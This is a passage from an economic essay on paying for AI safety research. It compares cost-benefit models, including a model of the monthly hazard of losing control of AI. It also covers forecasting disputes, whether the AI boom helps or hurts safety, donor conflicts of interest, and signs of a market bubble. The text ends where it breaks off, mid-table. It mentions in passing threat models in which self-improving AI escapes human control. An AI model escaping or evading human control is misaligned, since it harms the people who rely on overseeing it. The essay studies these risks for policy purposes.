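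For the main result, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years. He also assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending in the model is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk to 0.67 percent. This calculation puts no value on future generations. Counting one future generation, as large as the present population, raises the best level of spending to 29.5 percent of GDP a year.

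Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In a third of the runs, the best level was zero because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it.

These percentages deserve little weight, because the main one is inconsistent with the value of life it assumes. Spending 15.8 percent of $56,000 every year for ten years costs about $88,000 a person, but a fall in risk of 0.33 percentage points is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cause appears to be that Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption but spending as a share of ten years' income, which makes lives look ten times too valuable relative to spending. With matching units, the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth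 of safety under the main assumptions, so the best amount to spend would be zero.

The opening argument about Covid still holds, since people would pay a lot to escape a 1 percent risk of death. But it doesn't show how much of the risk their money would remove.

### An ordinary government calculation

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley check whether a list of measures that the US government could buy passes, as a whole, the cost-benefit test that federal agencies already use. They don't try to find the ideal amount to spend.

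Shulman and Thornley begin with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 percent risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 percent risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together, these amount to a risk of at least 17 percent a century, or about 1.85 percent a decade if the risk stays constant. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and the world's population should stay below 9 billion until 2035. An average American therefore has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

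They estimate these costs:

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biodefence plans in the 2023 federal budget request, extended to ten years | $176.4 billion |
| Monitoring of waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Reducing the risk of nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |

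The total is just under $320 billion, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion. They expect the package to lower the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range when they did the calculation, this benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. If the government pays everything now and the benefit arrives only after ten years, it is still worth $646 billion at a discount rate of 7 percent.

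They consider these assumptions too cautious. If the package lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, a life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3 percent, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that all fit the evidence about ours, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. That estimate covers the whole package, and AI accounts for only about 3 percent of the listed costs, so the package could pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI safety money achieved nothing.

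The pandemic measures also have a separate argument in their favor that AI safety lacks. A pandemic as bad as Covid-19 occurs about once a century and costs the United States about $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly risk by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year. This calculation doesn't require guessing the odds of an unprecedented disaster. On the same cautious assumptions, the $10 billion of AI spending would have to provide about one sixty-fifth of the package's 0.1-point reduction in risk to pay for itself. That seems plausible if AI causes more than half of the total risk, as Ord estimates, but Shulman and Thornley don't test it.

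Their broader aim is to separate this spending from longtermism, the view that it matters greatly how humanity's distant future goes. A government that treated the loss of all future generations as overwhelmingly bad could justify extreme sacrifices for a tiny cut in risk, and voters would remove it from office. About 80 percent of the American life-years that the package saves would go to people alive today. Those life-years are worth $517 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if nobody else is counted. If this is right, supporters of safety spending don't have to persuade people to share a vision of the future, which is the hard part of starting a social bubble.

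Shulman and Thornley apply the same arithmetic to a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the global risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries that split the cost would gain from it.

### Paying in computing power

Safety research at an AI company requires money and also chips that could be training a stronger model or serving customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a company that divides its computing power among these three uses. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this period lasts 18 months, with 50 percent of the computing power going to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent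 to customers.

The danger of losing control of AI in any month is:

**λ = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)**

The danger of having a model of a given ability in use, h, builds up month by month. Each step to a stronger model adds a danger, k, that is the same however long the step takes. The stock of safety knowledge, S, reduces both dangers in the same proportion, so adding 0.69 to S halves all later danger. Half of the company's safety learning doesn't depend on how much computing power safety gets, for example because it comes from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power, so doubling that share speeds up overall learning by only about a fifth.

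Adding up λ over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is about 1.39, which means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

Gan then lets a regulator move computing power from customers to safety, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the service they would otherwise get during those 18 months. Giving safety a constant 14.8 percent of the computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 58 percent. If safety gets more than a third of the computing power at the start, and its share falls back to 5 percent halfway through the rise in capability, the probability drops to 51 percent for the same loss of service. If the probability is initially 25 percent instead of 75, this schedule lowers it to 14 percent. Shifting computing power early works better because early knowledge protects against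 everything that comes later, and because customers give up less while the company has fewer chips and weaker models.

The regulator could also take the computing power from capability research. This gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it delays the point at which research no longer needs half of the chips and they can go to customers. On Gan's main assumptions, taking computing power from customers costs less if they can use those chips. Taking it from capability research costs less if that research uses more than about 64 percent of the computing power. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers, including serving free users. On that figure, Anthropic should slow capability research to free computing power for extra safety work.

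A regulator would have to choose a rule before knowing how well safety research works. Gan tested this under thirteen assumptions about the research, such as how productive it is and whether its results still apply to stronger models. In the ten cases where safety work does not also make models more capable, a fixed rule chosen in advance leaves the probability of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points above what a regulator with full knowledge could achieve with the same kind of rule. In the three cases where it does, the gap reaches 5.9 points on the main assumptions. Waiting to find out how productive the research is would therefore gain very little, at least if the research works at all, since all thirteen cases assume it is more than an eighth as productive as in the main one.

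The model's inputs are guesses. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower that figure to 40 percent. The model can help with the timing of safety research that works, but it isn't evidence that the research works. In the model, safety knowledge also reduces danger as soon as it exists. A theory that becomes useful only in its fifth year wouldn't help during an 18-month sprint unless someone had started funding it years earlier.

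### Guessed probabilities

The Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan object in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has a good estimate of the risk. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from earlier crashes, but there are no similar past events for human extinction by AI. Scientists can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. AI has no comparable theory, so forecasters rely on judgement.

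Experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ enormously. In a tournament in late 2022, the middle half of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by AI before 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent. The median among specialist forecasters was 0.38 percent. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. More recently, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put the chance of disaster at 50 percent if developers press ahead as fast as they can, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

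A good record on other questions is little help in choosing between forecasters of rare dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. With a common scoring method, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show which one was better, so a forecaster could exaggerate every rare danger for a whole career without being detected.

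The $5 billion programme can be justified despite much of this disagreement, because it needs to lower the risk by only about one in a million. It would have to remove one part in 3,700 of a 0.38 percent risk, but all of a one-in-a-million risk.

But a finance ministry should be suspicious of a test this easy to pass. Anyone can describe a disaster that kills everybody and give it a small probability, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan bring up Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief worthwhile because the stakes are infinite. If each life is valued at $14.2 million, $5 billion of road improvements would pass the same test by saving 352 people, and officials could check the accident figures afterwards. A government with enough money could fund both, but if it has to choose, the roads are much easier to defend.

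Kapoor and Narayanan mainly oppose restrictions on AI development, though they also warn against using such guesses to multiply spending. They prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Much safety research could meet that standard, since a tool that finds faults in neural networks is useful whether or not AI threatens humanity. A mathematical theory that leads to no product would meet it less easily. One reader of the essay replied that uncertainty means the risk could also be high, and that policies should turn out well in that case too. That seems right, and it is the better argument for funding the theory.

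The US government already requires insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that it do the same for the most severe AI risks. This could improve estimates of the damage, but the probability would still be a guess.

### What a dollar buys

Even a reliable estimate of the probability of catastrophe would not show how much the programme reduces it. Gan admits in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research avoids. All of the calculations above rely on an assumption about this.

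The assumption about how much risk the money removes can reverse the result. In Jones's main case, spending a whole year's GDP removes half of the avoidable risk. At that rate, the first $5 billion would cut the risk by about 0.00006 percentage points. Even at the official $14.2 million a life, that cut is worth $2.9 billion, so the programme would cost more than it is worth. The worked example assumed a cut more than a thousand times larger for the same money, and no experiment has shown which assumption is closer to the truth.

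There are sensible reasons to think that the first few billion dollars would go further than this, although they don't let us estimate how much further. Jones chose the assumption with enormous budgets in mind, and funders with $5 billion could start with the most promising projects. AI safety is also a small field, where a few good researchers may make a large difference.

Some of the money might also pay for work that would have happened anyway. Another reader of Kapoor and Narayanan points out that companies try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of product development, which makes it hard to say what the risk would be without safety spending. This is less of a worry for slow research, because ten people working on a theory that nobody can sell are unlikely to duplicate a company's plans.

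### Research that arrives too late

The simplest way to account for the chance that safety research comes too late is to multiply its benefit by the probability that it matures in time. Forecasts of how much time is left vary about as much as forecasts of the risk.

On 13 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects this to take longer. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil sees about a 20 percent chance of AI that beats every human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, Erdil's opponent in that debate, puts the chance before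 2029 above 50 percent.

Suppose the $5 billion programme starts in January 2027 and takes ten years. On Erdil's forecast, the chance that it finishes before full automation is at least 50 percent. Patel gives no probability for a date that late, but 5 percent fairly illustrates Patel's outlook. The table applies these chances to the worked example, with the benefit arriving after ten years. It discounts the benefit to society at 7 percent a year and the company's gain at 15 percent.

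| Chance of finishing in time | Benefit to society | Gain to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $2.5 trillion | $250 million |
| 50 percent (Erdil) | $1.2 trillion | $120 million |
| 5 percent (Patel) | $120 billion | $12 million |

If the programme would cut the risk by 0.1 points, it passes the cost-benefit test for society in every row. Lateness matters more when slow research competes with faster work for the same money. Suppose the $5 billion could instead buy better testing of new models, which is certain to be ready in time but lowers the risk by only 0.02 points. If the slow programme has a 50 percent chance of finishing in time, it lowers the risk by 0.05 points on average and is the better purchase. At 5 percent, the average reduction falls to 0.005 points, and testing is much better. The two are equal at 20 percent, before any discounting.

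A donor who moves from Erdil's forecast to Patel's should therefore shift money from slow research to quick work, even if the donor has become more worried about AI. Forecasts can also change much faster than a research programme can. Earlier in 2026 Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but Patel's view changed in three months. A funder who followed every such change would repeatedly start and cancel ten-year projects.

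Multiplying by a single probability that the research finishes in time is crude. With AI that matches the best researchers, a ten-year programme might take only two or three years. If human researchers had already stated the problem precisely and built the tests, the AI could use that work. Results that arrive late may still help if the danger continues. But if the danger is a long way off, other people also have time to solve the problem, so the programme may be least needed in the cases where it finishes.

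### The gap that remains

Safety research can pass a cost-benefit test and still go unfunded. A government would gain from the research, but no law obliges it to fund everything that passes its own test. Shulman and Thornley conclude that the United States is "seriously underspending" on preventing catastrophes. The federal AI safety funding they cite is $20 million in National Science Foundation grants, one five-hundredth of the $10 billion they would allow over a decade. The Apollo program received far more money without having to pass a cost-benefit test.

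Enthusiasm could fill this gap by making politicians want to act on a calculation that already favours them. A tax could also fill it, and Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Supporters of safety spending in general have a stronger case for such a tax than for a bubble.

Slow research is harder to justify with a cost-benefit estimate. A broad estimate, such as 0.1 points for a whole package, may persuade a government to set up a safety budget, but it doesn't show whether any of that budget should go to the Alignment Research Center's theory. Officials will probably prefer projects with measurable results, and short forecasts give them another reason to do so. Sornette's argument for bubbles applies best here, because somebody has to back the theory without an estimate of its particular value.

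The AI boom is a problematic source of funding for long-term safety research because investment in AI may also shorten the time available to do that research. If the boom cut slow research's chance of finishing in time from 50 to 20 percent, it would have to fund two and a half times as much such research just to make up for the loss.

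## The case that AI enthusiasm works against safety

The AI boom could shorten the time available for the safety research it pays for, and it could also weaken the motive for funding that research. People fund safety research because they worry about what might go wrong, and in Gisler and Sornette's account, bubbles fund uncertain work because supporters stop worrying about this.

### Less fear of failure

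The astronaut Virgil Grissom had accepted the risks of spaceflight before the fire that killed him, but an AI catastrophe would also kill people who had never invested in AI, worked on it or voted for it.

Hobart and Huber, two leading defenders of bubbles, also see a conflict with safety. In a passage from *Boom* quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…*, they complain that "AI safetyism" dominates Silicon Valley. They fear that an obsession with aligning AI with human interests could slow progress and so become an existential risk itself. They compare it to the opposition to nuclear energy and fracking, and to the complaint that space exploration takes money from problems on Earth.

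They oppose caution that holds AI back, but ten people working on a theory of neural networks don't slow anyone down. If the theory worked, it might even speed up the use of AI, because customers would trust AI more.

A better reply is that a donor can be terrified of an AI catastrophe but relaxed about wasting money on research that fails. Slow safety research needs donors like this, since much of it probably will fail. Enthusiasm for AI makes people relaxed about both risks. Enthusiasm for safety could instead lead frightened donors to encourage one another to fund research that is unlikely to succeed. Sornette's plan for nuclear waste called for governments to combine the same fear of disaster with a tolerance for failed research, but none adopted it.

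The AI boom hasn't made people forget the danger, either. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI urged caution (NPR, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026). Anthropic also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its stock market listing (Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026). Investors bought the shares anyway, and the November listing raised more than $81 billion, a record, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026).

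People in the boom remained afraid, but the investment continued. FuturICT's members privately doubted a project they promoted together, and something similar may be happening in AI on a much larger scale. The argument from risk aversion is close to right about how people in the boom behave, though it is probably wrong about how they feel.

### What an extra dollar of boom money does

The boom pays for capability research as well as safety research, and capability research gets far more. An extra dollar of boom money therefore lowers the risk on balance only if:

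**s × q × a > (1 − s) × k × b**

Here s is the share of the dollar that goes to safety research, and q is the chance that this research finishes in time. If it does, each dollar spent on it removes an amount a of risk. A fraction k of the rest speeds up capability research, and each dollar spent that way adds an amount b of risk. The remainder serves customers, bids up the price of scarce chips, or replaces money the company would have raised anyway.

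The last column of this table shows the smallest ratio of good done per safety dollar to harm done per capability dollar (a/b) that satisfies the condition. The other numbers are only illustrations.

| Safety's share (s) | Chance of finishing in time (q) | Share of the rest that speeds up AI (k) | Break-even a/b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 50% | 19 |
| 1% | 50% | 50% | 99 |
| 5% | 5% | 50% | 190 |
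| 5% | 50% | 10% | 3.8 |

A ratio of 19 isn't absurd. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, an article for the Law and Political Economy Project, Scherer cites forecasts that the large technology companies will spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. Another million dollars would make almost no difference to that total, but it could pay a few safety researchers for a year or more. The boom, however, brings much larger sums. The forecast increase alone is $240 billion, and that much money does affect how fast AI develops.

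The effect also depends on who sells the shares. If an early employee sells shares to another investor and gives the proceeds to a safety research group, the AI company receives nothing, so the gift adds to safety research and little or nothing to capability research. If the company sells new shares, it can spend the proceeds on training a stronger model. The argument is therefore a reason not to fuel the boom in order to fund safety, but it isn't a reason for people who already own AI shares to keep them.

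Money may also be a poor substitute for time. In Gan's model, only half of a company's safety learning depends on computing power, and that half grows with the square root of safety's share. Suppose the same rule holds for the amount of computing power. If a boom doubles the safety team's chips but halves the time it has, the team learns:

**0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √2) ≈ 0.60**

That is about 60 percent of what it would have learned without the boom. To learn as much in half the time, it would need nine times as many chips. But a shorter race means fewer months of exposure to dangerous models, which makes up for part of the loss.

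Anthropic replies that capability spending by a careful company can reduce the risk, which would make b negative. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build AI responsibly and still succeed, and so raises the standard for the whole industry. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an October 2026 exchange in which Amodei defended this strategy against Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies on behalf of the safety movement. Calvin's charges included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

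Amodei considered the spending ordinary business and admitted some mistakes elsewhere. Amodei wrote that the strategy is "hugely more effective" when the company pursuing it is at the frontier, and listed steps that had cost Anthropic money: supporting SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular, putting strong safeguards against biological weapons on its models, and delaying the release of a powerful model.

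These steps are good evidence that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices for safety. But b is negative only if Anthropic's success also makes its rivals more careful, by enough to outweigh the extra speed. SB 53 counts in Amodei's favour because it binds the rivals too. The biological safeguards count only if other companies copy them, or if customers would otherwise have used a less careful company's models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers Adler knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals or how much more careful it makes them, so b could be positive or negative.

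### Donors who own AI shares

Even money that adds nothing to capability research can bias the work it funds. Many of Anthropic's early employees came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. The company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Some of this money will probably go to groups that study or oversee AI companies.

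On the day of the listing, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists are too entangled with the industry to restrain it and too willing to let AI inherit the future. Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead.

Such ties can influence funding even if nobody gives an order. Suppose one group wants money for a tool that inspects neural networks, and another wants to campaign for a ban on AI that builds better AI. Donors who made their fortunes at an AI company, and whose friends still work there, will tend to find the first group more convincing. Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, have compared this to drug companies paying for research on their own drugs. Some expect the new money to go overwhelmingly to technical research and political campaigns to remain short of funds.

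This bias could help long-term safety research at first. The Alignment Research Center's theoretical work threatens nobody's business, so donors who used to work at AI companies can support it without wishing harm to their old employers. The bias would become a problem if ten years of research showed that a popular way of building AI could never be made safe, because by then the researchers might depend entirely on those donors.

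Another worry is that the new money could make grantees less honest. A post on the same forum, *incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, describes a movement in which grantees can be unusually frank with their funders. If every group pitches its work directly to the same newly rich employees, some will exaggerate, and the others may feel they have to.

One contributor to the forum proposed a test of these fears. If they are right, within five years fortunes made from Anthropic should provide more than 40 percent of the money for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than other groups. If most of the money comes from outside the industry and the groups' findings lead to binding limits on Anthropic, the fears were mistaken. The contributor had no current figures, so it is hard to know how far the process has gone.

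Criticism of Anthropic has continued so far. The day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI even as the company warns that such AI could escape human control. They also say that Anthropic has quietly weakened its safety pledges, lobbied for self-serving regulation and used "safety branding" to attract investors and staff. The philosopher Crary (2026) similarly warns in *doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy* that philanthropy can launder a reputation, as when gas companies advertise their work with conservationists.

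More than 1,000 people had signed the statement within a week. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include AI safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. But many of the best-known signatories are professors, several of them retired, whose income doesn't depend on gifts from AI employees, so their signatures don't show what a small charity would sign while waiting for such a gift.

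Amodei told Calvin that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't attract harsh criticism almost every day. That is the right attitude, but donors could discourage critics even if Amodei doesn't. In an online discussion of the conflict of interest, one Anthropic employee said they hadn't noticed their shares affecting them when they argued inside the company for commercially costly steps. The employee thought that colleagues and friends distort a person's judgement far more than shares do. This may well be true, and it supports the worry about donors, because people who leave Anthropic to become philanthropists will keep many of the same friends.

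Conflict-of-interest rules can stop a grantmaker from funding a relative, but they are much less useful against a preference that a whole community shares, since nobody in particular gains from it. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* names Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, as one of two main channels expected for the new money. In its *Conflict of Interest Policy*, Coefficient acknowledges that many of its staff have close ties to organisations that benefit from its grants. It sees these ties as a source of useful knowledge as well as of conflicts, and it promises to handle cases of personal gain openly and fairly.

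The community is also small. *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) points out that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is married to a co-founder of GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Coefficient grew. The AI publication Transformer had to disclose in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that a person in the article had donated to Transformer's publisher.

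Some grantees have looked for other donors. METR, a nonprofit that tests powerful models before their release, now gets money from the Pew Charitable Trusts and several foundations outside the usual network, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. But METR can test an unreleased model only if the company that built it agrees, so new donors have not made METR independent of AI companies. The Alignment Research Center depends less on them because it can study small networks of its own without anyone's permission.

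### Critics who see too much fear

Other people distrust safety money because they think it frightens the public. In *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* (Techdirt, 2024), Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that effective altruism attracted supporters with evidence-based charity for the world's poor and then turned to AI doom. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026), Shyam Sankar, an executive at the software company Palantir, describes the movement's ideas and money as an "unseen force" behind the debate about AI safety and accuses its members of trying to restrict Americans' access to AI.

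In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger of self-improving AI, in a post that more than a hundred million people read within a day. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon had belonged to an organised network of people worried about AI before joining any AI company, and that the network helped to spread the story. Goertzel accepts that the fear seems sincere.

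Goertzel describes safety enthusiasm as outsiders see it: people who share a conviction encourage one another to make sacrifices, then publicise them. Their worry may still be justified, but anyone who hopes to fund research through this enthusiasm should expect the same accusation. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, replies that critics are judging the movement by its loudest minority, and that many members, even in AI safety, don't believe AI will kill everyone.

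The Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), while critics of the administration call this a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI. If officials come to see all safety research as part of the movement, a mathematician working on safety could find it harder to get a federal grant, even if they have never predicted a catastrophe.

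Critics on the left complain that fear of a distant catastrophe takes attention away from more immediate harm. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites grants for research on superhuman AI as evidence that such fears already influence funding. Scherer thinks policymakers are missing a financial danger. Eight technology companies make up nearly 40 percent of the value of America's main share index, and loans on many data centres fall due within a few years. Millions of people could lose their jobs or savings in a crash, even if AI merely develops more slowly than investors expect. Politicians who warn of an AI apocalypse accept the industry's claim that AI is about to transform everything, and so help inflate the bubble.

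Part of this argument is out of date. Scherer says that language models are unreliable by nature and have brought no measurable gain in productivity, and cites a 2025 study in which AI tools slowed programmers down by 19 percent. By October 2026, Calvin's list of charges against Anthropic included the fact that its model Claude was leading 26 percent of AI development tasks. However, neither the financial warning nor the point about hype depends on AI being useless.

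The Center for AI Safety takes the risk of an AI apocalypse seriously, yet one of its charges is close to Scherer's. According to Constantin, it accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while pitching it to investors as a core advantage. An investor who reads that AI might overpower humanity also learns how powerful Anthropic expects its products to become. Safety campaigners who repeat the warning may therefore unintentionally attract money to capability research. Researchers could avoid some of this by telling donors which fault in a neural network they hope to find, without mentioning catastrophe, though they would probably raise less money.

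## Is the AI boom a social bubble?

Whether the AI boom could pay for ten years of safety research depends partly on why companies and investors are spending so much. They can probably keep spending through a bad year if they have good reason to expect a profit, but they may all stop at once if they are spending mainly because everyone around them is.

Some of the people involved already call the AI boom a bubble. *AI's double bubble trouble* (Thornhill, 2025) quotes Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI, who expects AI to transform the economy but also thinks "a lot of people will lose a lot of money". It also quotes Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, as saying "Bubbles are great. May the bubbles continue." These remarks don't settle whether the boom is a social bubble, because Taylor was talking about what investors might lose and Schmidt was praising what their money builds.

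Gisler and Sornette's definition, together with their accounts of Apollo and the Human Genome Project, suggests four tests:

1. People commit more money and effort than a sober forecast would support.
2. They do so partly because other supporters encourage them.
3. They worry less about losses as the boom goes on.
4. They expect large results soon.

Mutual encouragement matters most. People can overspend through simple miscalculation, and they can take risks or expect quick results on perfectly good evidence.

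### Spending and sales

Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, own much of the computing power that AI runs on. *AI Bubble* (Landoni and Wang, 2025, updated October 2026) puts the four companies' capital spending at about $411 billion in 2025. In July 2026 the companies expected to spend between $720 billion and $745 billion in 2026, roughly 78 percent more than in 2025. That is also well above the $650 billion in forecasts cited by Scherer.

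| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 | Share of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $130–145 billion | 65–72% |
| Microsoft | $175 billion | 62% |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | 48–51% |
| Amazon | $220 billion | 31% |

Some of this money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. But large, profitable companies have rarely put so much of their revenue into one new technology.

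To see what sales would justify the spending, Landoni and Wang borrow a method from the investor Harris Kupperman. Suppose the companies spend $732.5 billion, the middle of the range, on equipment that lasts ten years on average. They then lose $73.25 billion a year as it wears out. If they also want a 20 percent return, they need another $146.5 billion a year. Kupperman assumes that only 25 cents of each dollar of sales is left to cover these two amounts:

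**(73.25 + 146.5) / 0.25 ≈ $879 billion of revenue a year**

Boston Consulting Group is less pessimistic. It estimates that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs $42.1 billion to build and needs $15 billion of revenue a year. At that ratio, this year's spending needs about $261 billion of revenue a year.

Actual sales are much lower, but they have grown very fast. OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. At that rate, Anthropic brings in about $32 billion a year, and the two companies together bring in roughly $82 billion.

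If that figure doubled every year, it would pass $261 billion in about 20 months and $879 billion in almost three and a half years. Thornhill cites an estimate by the technology analysts Azeem Azhar and Nathan Warren that about a third of AI investment goes into equipment, such as chips, that is useful for the most advanced work for only about three years. On Kupperman's assumptions, many of the chips would therefore be out of date before the sales arrived.

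This comparison is rough. The four companies also earn money from AI through advertising, their own software and many smaller customers, so the gap is narrower than it looks. But they need a return on their 2025 spending and next year's spending too.

OpenAI shows how quickly the forecast can change. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost triple that of a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Annualised revenue then stayed roughly flat for two months and ended November nearly 20 percent below the company's target. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026).

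A sober forecaster could still defend this year's spending, but only by assuming that sales will keep growing about as fast as they have. Spending that would lose money if growth paused for a year is much harder to defend.

### Share prices and Anthropic's listing

Landoni and Wang treat expensive shares and excessive investment as separate claims that need separate evidence, because investors can overpay for shares in a company that invests wisely or pay a fair price for shares in one that doesn't.

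Share prices give mixed evidence of a bubble. In October 2026 the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, traded at 19 times the profits that analysts expected over the next year, slightly below its average for the past five years. But it traded at 41 times average profits over the previous ten years, close to its dot-com peak of about 44. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, traded at about 18 times its expected profits, which looks cheap for such a fast-growing company.

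Nvidia's shares may be overpriced even if they trade at a sensible multiple of its profits. Those profits come from the capital spending of companies like Microsoft and Meta, so if these companies are overspending, Nvidia's profits are inflated.

Wang and Chen propose a more thorough check of each part of the market. An analyst would measure how much that part depends on AI, estimate its value from expected earnings, look for accelerating prices, track hype and new share sales, and ask whether the infrastructure can pay for itself. The analyst would then classify it as a buildout, a boom, a bubble risk or a fragile bubble. In May 2026 Wang and Chen concluded that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They were most worried about privately owned model developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data centres.

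This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but Wang and Chen did not run the tests they designed. Their verdict would also be hard to refute, because a crash in almost any part of the market would count as evidence of a localised bubble.

One of their proposed checks is the test for faster-than-exponential price growth that Sornette's group uses. It would now be awkward to apply to chip shares, because the main index of American chipmakers fell about 24 percent between its June high and 19 October, so any bubble in them would already have begun to deflate.

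Anthropic's shares have not traded long enough for such a test. Its November listing broke SpaceX's June record of $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day, according to Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026). Five days later the shares fell below their IPO price, which Faridi (2026) calls a sharp reversal in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. By 3 December they had reached a new high, according to two bulletins in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) and *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026). The closing price for that day is calculated from the figures in these bulletins.

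| Date | Anthropic's share price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83 | – |
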